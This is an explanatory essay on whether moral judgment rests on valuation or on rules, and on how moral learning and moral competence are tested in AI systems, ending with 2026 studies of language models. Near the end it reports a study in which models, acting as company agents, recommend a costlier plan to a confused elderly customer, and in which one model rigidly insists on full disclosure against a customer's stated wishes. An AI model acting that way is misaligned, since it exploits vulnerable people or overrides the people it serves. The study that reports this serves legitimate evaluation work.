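The label "deontological" may also cover preferences too different for either theory to explain in the same way. *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* (Zoh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates Rawlsian from Kantian preferences, named after the philosophers John Rawls and Immanuel Kant, and compares both with utilitarian preferences in a task where people repeatedly divide harm between one person and a group of three. A theory that attributes all refusals to a single source, whether emotion or stored values, would have to explain why Rawlsian and Kantian preferences differ.

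### The evaluative mind

Haas's 2023 chapter "The Evaluative Mind" presents her claim about morality as part of a much broader claim about the mind. She argues that valuation solves the mind's constant problem of selecting among competing things to look at, remember or do. In one of her examples, each eye is shown a different image, and people see the two images alternate. If one image has been paired with a reward, people tend to see it first or for longer, and if it has been paired with a punishment, they tend to see the other.

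Haas holds that the mind constantly rates things as better or worse, as well as representing how they are. She considers two stronger claims and endorses neither. The first is that valuation guides every selection the mind makes. A single counterexample would refute this, and she thinks evolution has probably left the mind with some abilities that don't depend on valuation in any interesting way. The second is that valuation comes before perception and thought, so that people have the memories and beliefs they have because of what they find better or worse. She worries that nothing could refute this claim, because a determined theorist can redescribe almost any behaviour as the pursuit of reward.

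She says researchers could refute the weaker thesis by finding a meaningful number of cases in which the mind selects something and valuation clearly plays no part. Choosing the worse of two pictured wrongs might be one such case, if the reported lack of activity in the valuation areas is confirmed.

The weaker thesis gives Haas only limited support against May. She says that selection depends on valuation but is not the same thing. Moral judgment could therefore depend on valuation, as she says memory does, and still apply principles. To conclude that moral judgment needs no rules because valuation occurs throughout the mind, she would also need the claim that moral judgment requires nothing beyond valuation, and none of the imaging studies tested that.

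The unsolved question of where biological rewards come from also matters here. Evolution could easily have made food rewarding, but it is harder to see why a distant stranger's suffering should register as bad. If moral rewards come instead from progress towards goals that people set themselves, one such goal might be "be an honest person" or "never betray a friend". The rewards would then depend on a principle, and May could reasonably claim that valuation still depends on rules from the start.

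### Psychopathy and damaged valuation

Haas's most testable prediction is that psychopathy is a disorder of valuation. She proposes that people with psychopathic traits, who are typically callous, manipulative and without remorse, may be unable to predict bad outcomes or to adjust properly after experiencing them. Many researchers instead attribute these traits to a lack of empathy. If Haas is right, people with psychopathic traits should also do badly at economic decisions that don't involve other people. She cites evidence that they do worse on risky choices, including the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players have to learn that the decks with the biggest wins lose money overall.

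Greene and Young (2020) offer partial support, though they favor an opposing theory. They suggest that impulsiveness in psychopaths may ultimately come from abnormal reward processing, and cite a finding that psychopaths who harm impulsively have heightened brain responses to reward. But they list this alongside weak emotional responses to harm, and a person could have both problems. Poor gambling would then be evidence of a valuation deficit, but not that the deficit causes the callousness.

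The prediction also creates a difficulty for Haas. If psychopaths have damaged valuation, and if valuation produces moral judgment, their moral judgment should be seriously impaired. The evidence is mixed. According to May and colleagues, some incarcerated psychopaths have trouble distinguishing moral rules from conventions, such as a rule against talking out of turn in class, but others don't. Haas could say that the damage is partial, or that psychopaths have learned to repeat the verdicts of the people around them. But the second answer allows a person to reach ordinary verdicts without ordinary valuation, which she needs to deny.

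Evidence from adults with damage to the vmPFC raises the same difficulty more sharply. May and colleagues report that these patients show weakened emotional responses across many kinds of decision, from card games to where to eat dinner, which fits very well with a general valuation system. Yet the patients mostly give normal answers when asked how a hypothetical choice should go, including in many moral dilemmas, while they struggle to decide what to do themselves. Their unusually utilitarian answers in cases like Footbridge are an exception. On the whole, damage to general valuation seems to impair choosing more than judging, which is also the pattern in the study with the paired pictures.

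Timing may explain some of this. People who suffer the damage as adults had years of normal moral learning beforehand, whereas psychopathy probably begins early in development. Haas could therefore argue that people need valuation to acquire moral judgment, even if they can later make moral judgments with less of it. This claim is weaker than the one in her 2019 commentary, but the evidence from the patients gives it some support.

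### What May and Haas agreed on

Three years after their exchange, May and Haas wrote a chapter with Clifford Workman and Hyemin Han. In the section on moral learning, they endorse much of what Haas had argued. They conclude that people seem to use the same algorithms and neural mechanisms to choose a car as to decide whom to blame for wrongdoing, citing Shenhav and Greene's study in support. This is a strong claim, because the direct comparison of lives and money had pointed to separate brain areas.

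In the chapter, May and colleagues take no side on whether people follow rules. They present the learning approach as a complement to earlier work on emotion and reasoning, and they describe even quick moral intuitions as the product of sophisticated unconscious learning and inference. This description leaves room for May to read "inference" as applying principles and for Haas to read "learning" as updating values.

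The chapter establishes that neither Haas nor May thinks the brain has a mechanism just for morality. May's rationalism never needed one. People follow rules in chess, grammar and tax law, so the ability to apply a rule is as domain-general as the ability to assign a value. Evidence that moral judgment uses general mechanisms therefore can't by itself favour Haas over May.

How people judge intentions illustrates the remaining dispute. May and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the temporoparietal junction. Participants then judged failed attempts to harm someone less harshly, apparently because they gave less weight to the intention and more to the fact that nobody got hurt. This brain area helps people infer what others are thinking in nonmoral situations too, and it plainly affects moral verdicts. But working out what someone intended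 differs from assigning a value to it, so this part of moral judgment needs something besides valuation. It is still unclear whether the brain then applies a principle about intentional harm or simply assigns a worse value to malice.

Rules could also act on values directly. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* describes a hypothesis that the lateral prefrontal cortex represents shared moral norms and reduces the value that other brain areas give to ill-gotten gains. The hypothesis is modeled on dieting, where a long-term health goal makes a doughnut less attractive. If so, the final choice depends on value, as Haas says, and norms help set that value, as May would say.

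Maier, Cheung and Lieder reverse the direction of influence by proposing that people learn when to trust their moral rules. Suppose someone makes a great sacrifice to keep a promise and sees it end badly for everyone. The person might then assign a lower value to keeping that kind of promise, or to the whole strategy of following rules. If the strategy loses value, the person should become readier to weigh good and bad consequences, even in dilemmas that have nothing to do with promises.

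## Moral learning and moral competence in AI systems

Haas concludes from her account of moral judgment that if people learn moral values through the same mechanisms that teach them to seek or avoid other things, artificial agents might be able to learn moral values that way too. In *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, Haas (2020) uses this idea to address the "translation problem" of how to turn knowledge about human norms and values into something engineers can build into a machine. The Moral Turing Test is an older proposal, in which a machine passes if people can't tell its moral responses from a person's.

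Haas says that the translation problem is easier to solve if she is right about the human mind. But reinforcement learning might produce a fair-minded machine even if May is right that people apply principles. Building one also wouldn't show that people learn morality the same way, any more than a chess program that searches millions of positions shows how a grandmaster thinks.

The inference also leaves open where an artificial agent's moral rewards would come from, if not from its programmer. The agent must also be able to represent whatever it is supposed to value. A machine that registers only coins, for example, could not evaluate equality. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, a report on a seminar Haas gave, the mind can evaluate abstract things such as equality and justice as well as food and fire.

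### Learning to make a fair offer

Haas's most detailed proposal is *Moral Gridworlds* (2020). A gridworld is a simple simulated environment made of squares, where an agent can move to a neighbouring square or act where it is. Haas describes a set of gridworlds for teaching agents to value moral actions and states of affairs, and works through one about fairness.

Haas's account uses the Ultimatum Game, a standard experiment in behavioural economics. One player, the Proposer, receives some money and offers part of it to the other, the Responder. If the Responder accepts, they split the money as offered; if not, neither gets anything. Responders often reject low offers, even though a small amount is more than nothing.

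Suppose the Proposer has 10 coins and offers 2. A Responder that values only money accepts, because 2 is more than 0. Now suppose the Responder also dislikes inequality and loses half a point for every coin of difference between the two players. The offer would leave the players 6 coins apart, so accepting it is worth 2 − 3 = −1. Rejecting is worth 0, so the Responder rejects. An offer of 3 would leave them 4 coins apart, so accepting it is worth 3 − 2 = 1, and the Responder accepts.

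A Proposer rewarded only for money would learn from this to offer 3, since an offer of 2 earns it nothing. Its offers would become fairer although it placed no value on fairness. A designer could make the Proposer itself value fairness by subtracting a penalty for inequality from its reward too, but the result depends heavily on the size of the penalty.

| Offer | Coins kept | Difference | Reward if each coin of difference costs 0.4 | Reward if it costs 0.6 |
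|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

At 0.4, the Proposer does best by offering as little as the Responder will take, while at 0.6 it does best by splitting the money equally. The agent learns which offer brings the most reward, but the designer has in effect already decided how fair the agent will be.

Haas considers multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps separate scores for separate goals. An offer of 3 would score 7 for money and −4 for fairness, and an offer of 5 would score 5 and 0. Neither offer is better on both counts, so the scores show what the agent gives up by choosing one over the other. Haas notes that this approach would be even more attractive for modeling honesty alongside money and fairness. *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, a survey of machine ethics that discusses her proposal, explains that with a single score,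 an agent that partly satisfies every moral value can get the same total as one that satisfies nearly all of them and completely ignores one.

Separate scores for money and fairness make the trade-off visible, but the agent still needs a way to choose a single offer. Haas's framework contains a partial answer. She wants to model how people actually behave, not to program a moral theory, so human play in the Ultimatum Game can serve as the benchmark. The designer would adjust the agent until it traded off money and fairness roughly as people do, without having to decide what is fair. But someone must still choose which people to use as the benchmark, since offers vary between societies. The approach also assumes that how people behave is a good guide to how a machine should behave.

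Haas says that the game appears to track fairness, but that tracking it doesn't explain how fairness works. Her gridworld needs only the benchmark, and she suggests that building it might be one way to start investigating the explanation. The distinction matters because the money-minded Proposer could match human offers perfectly and still offer 3 coins only because 2 would be rejected.

Haas's paper, subtitled "A Theoretical Proposal", describes an environment for training agents but reports no results from any. According to the survey, such grids are also unlikely to scale. A grid offers a short list of separate actions, but an agent that manages electricity might have to decide how much power to use and how much to buy. Even if each amount is limited to whole numbers of watt-hours from 0 to 1,000, there are about a million combinations.

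### Helping when it costs more

People usually deal with hidden motives by asking about intentions, which is hard to do with a machine. *The Puzzle of Evaluating Moral Cognition in Artificial Agents* (2023), by Reinecke and colleagues including Haas, addresses this difficulty. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, human moral judgment often depends on intangible properties such as intention, which may have no natural counterpart in artificial agents. It may therefore be difficult to compare humans and machines directly.

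In *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023), Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, again including Haas, proposed a measure of moral motivation that uses only behaviour. The idea is that someone who helps for moral reasons should be less put off when helping requires more sacrifice than someone who helps for other reasons. Their example is a person who volunteers at a charity, possibly to impress a date. If the date moves to another shift and the volunteer goes home, the motive was probably the date. If the volunteer stays, and keeps coming when the shifts get longer, the motive looks more moral.

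Mao and colleagues set two conditions for concluding that one agent acts more morally than another. The first agent must be less sensitive to the cost of morally relevant behaviour, and it must still respond sensibly to the cost of morally neutral behaviour. The second condition excludes people who persist only because they are slow to react to any cost. A volunteer who stays through longer shifts but stops going to a café that doubles its prices would meet both conditions.

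To test this, they built a simulated orchard inspired by experiments in which toddlers put down a toy to help an adult. A tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat any of it. A short agent can reach only the shrubs, and its attempts to grasp fruit there succeed only 30% of the time. It can digest only yellow fruit, but the tall agent can't tell yellow from red, so the short agent has to signal what it needs. The researchers counted it as helping when the short agent tried and failed to get a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked it and dropped it, and the short agent then ate it.

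The researchers put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit, so the tall agent had to give up more eating time to help. It could feed itself without crossing the desert, and it couldn't eat on the way across. During training the desert's size was 0 or an odd number up to 15. In the tests the sizes were even numbers from 0 to 20, so some deserts were larger than any in training. The agents' networks no longer learned during the tests, but a memory component let the agents adapt to what they found.

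The researchers gave the tall agent a reason to help by changing its reward:

adjusted reward = reward from fruit − β × (tall agent's recent reward − short agent's recent reward)

The subtraction applies only when the tall agent is ahead. "Recent reward" is a running total that fades over time, and β (beta) sets how much being ahead matters. Suppose the tall agent eats a fruit worth 1 and is then 3 points ahead. With β at 0.75, its adjusted reward for that moment is 1 − 2.25 = −1.25. With β at 0.25, it is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the agent still gains by eating.

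Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents with different levels of built-in concern for inequality (β = 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25). All three helped less as the desert grew. The agent with the highest β consistently helped more than the middle one, and the agent with the lowest stopped helping altogether once helping became harder. This ranking matches the built-in levels, which is some evidence that the measure works, but it doesn't show that an agent can acquire such concern on its own.

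The researchers tested only the first of their two conditions, and they say they can't yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. The agent that helped most may simply have been inflexible. They think that if they removed the short agent, the tall agents probably wouldn't understand the difference and would behave much as before.

There are other reasons to be wary of persistence. It can come from habit, as when the well-fed rat keeps pressing its lever, or from a strong selfish motive, as a volunteer who is very much in love may put up with very long shifts. The adjusted reward also isn't quite concern for the other agent, because it penalises being ahead, and the tall agent can reduce its lead by eating less as well as by helping.

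Although the agents used reinforcement learning, the experiment doesn't test Haas's theory of human judgment. Mao and colleagues designed their measure to work whether moral cognition is innate or learned, and whether or not it uses domain-general mechanisms.

### Moral performance and moral competence

In 2026 Haas returned to the problem of motives, this time in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, published in *Nature*, has eleven authors, including Haas and May. These models already give a great deal of moral advice. May told the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that many people prefer a model's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist.

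The paper distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, whatever produces them, and it is competent if it bases those outputs on morally relevant considerations. A model that advises against lying to a friend because it has seen similar advice thousands of times performs well. To be competent, it would have to base that advice on what is wrong with the lie, and change the advice if those reasons no longer applied.

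The difference between moral performance and moral competence matters in practice because nobody can test a model on every situation it will meet. Haas, May and their colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, for example if hospitals use it to help allocate organs for transplant.

One obstacle is what the paper calls the facsimile problem. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, describe it as the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Language models have read most of the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, so a good answer to the footbridge dilemma may be little more than recall. Haas, May and their colleagues propose testing models on new cases designed to expose imitation. One such case, which is unlikely to have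 a stock answer online, involves artificial insemination and a family in which a father is also a half-brother. They also want evaluators to repeat each case with different wording and formats. In one study they cite, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief reply.

A second obstacle is that moral cases involve many considerations, and which of them matter depends on the context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. The paper recommends building test cases in which evaluators can change both morally relevant and irrelevant details. A competent model's answer should depend on whether the lie protects a surprise party, but not on the day it is told.

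Moral pluralism is harder to test for, because norms differ between cultures and areas of life, and a single answer key would treat one culture's norms as correct. The authors suggest that testing for it may require a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. May doesn't think current models are morally competent, though he says future ones might be.

None of this relies on valuation. The definition of competence requires a model to respond to the right considerations, but it leaves open whether the model does so by assigning them values, by applying principles or by some other process. The proposed tests would work equally well for any of these. That may be part of why Haas and May could co-author the paper, and it means the roadmap neither extends nor supports Haas's 2019 argument.

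The roadmap's standard for moral competence fits poorly with part of Haas's argument. A child whose model-free system has learned not to hit will respond correctly in most playgrounds, but not beside a hot stove, where hitting someone's hand away could prevent a burn. By the roadmap's definition, that system gives moral performance without competence. A model-based system does better because it can respond to the danger of a burn. If much of human moral judgment comes from stored values, as Haas's account allows, people may often fall short of the standard that she and her colleagues set for machines.

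### Early tests of the approach

Libert and colleagues tested whether models' verdicts change when nothing morally relevant has changed, which is one symptom of missing competence. They gave nine models three scenarios in which the model acts as an agent for a company. In one, it monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing, and it has been told to wait for legal review although the evidence points to acting immediately. In another, it must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it must decide how openly to answer a customer's question about data policy.

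Each scenario came in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, and the researchers ran each combination 100 times. They checked whether a model's choices stayed stable across wordings, moved in a consistent direction as the stakes rose, and were not close to an even split. They didn't treat either choice as correct. In further versions, everyone involved and everyone in authority favoured the same option, and the researchers checked whether the model chose it.

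No model passed every test in all three scenarios. For eight of the nine, changing only the wording shifted how often they chose an action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. The largest shift was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same model did respond to the size of the extra cost, which was a relevant factor. Averaged over the wordings, it recommended the expensive plan 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial and 2% of the time when the extra cost reached half the customer's pension.

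These results are good evidence against competence, because a model whose verdict depends on phrasing can't be basing it only on the moral features of the case. High scores would be weaker evidence for competence, because a model can give stable verdicts without responding much to reasons. On the data question, Claude Sonnet chose full disclosure almost every time, and kept choosing it after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said they would rather read the policy online. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that training models to score well on their test could push them towards rigid rule-following. Three scripted scenarios are also a small sample, and newer models have replaced several of those tested.

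In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the pessimists, among whom they count Haas and her co-authors, have gone too far. They accept that competence is the right target but think some tests underestimate what models can do. Their main example is MoReBench, a benchmark in which philosophers write a checklist of what a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Leading models covered only about 70% of the points in ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write checklists, as the philosophers had. On 100 cases, the checklists of three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points.

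This correction is fair, because a short answer to a dilemma leaves out a lot that its writer knows. But four much smaller models did almost as well, at 81.2% to 86.2%, although their ordinary answers scored below 60%. If a small model can list nearly everything a philosopher would, listing considerations may not be a demanding test of moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar themselves distinguish knowing the considerations from organising them into a reasonable answer.

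*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, by Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues including Lazar (2026), addresses the worry about irrelevant details more directly. The researchers had eight models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then added distractions such as an emotional story or an unrelated chat. The distractions often changed the number of features listed, but the content stayed much the same. On a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 is identical, lists made with and without distractions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases. The researchers caution that a model could also score well by producing the same generic list every time.

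These findings may be compatible with the unstable verdicts that Libert and colleagues found. A model could reliably recognise that the elderly customer is vulnerable and on a small pension, yet whether it recommends the plan could still depend on how the request is phrased. Kilov and colleagues asked their models only for lists of features, so they couldn't detect that. The roadmap's method of swapping details could detect it if evaluators asked for the features and the verdict together, then checked whether changing a feature the model had called important also changed the verdict.
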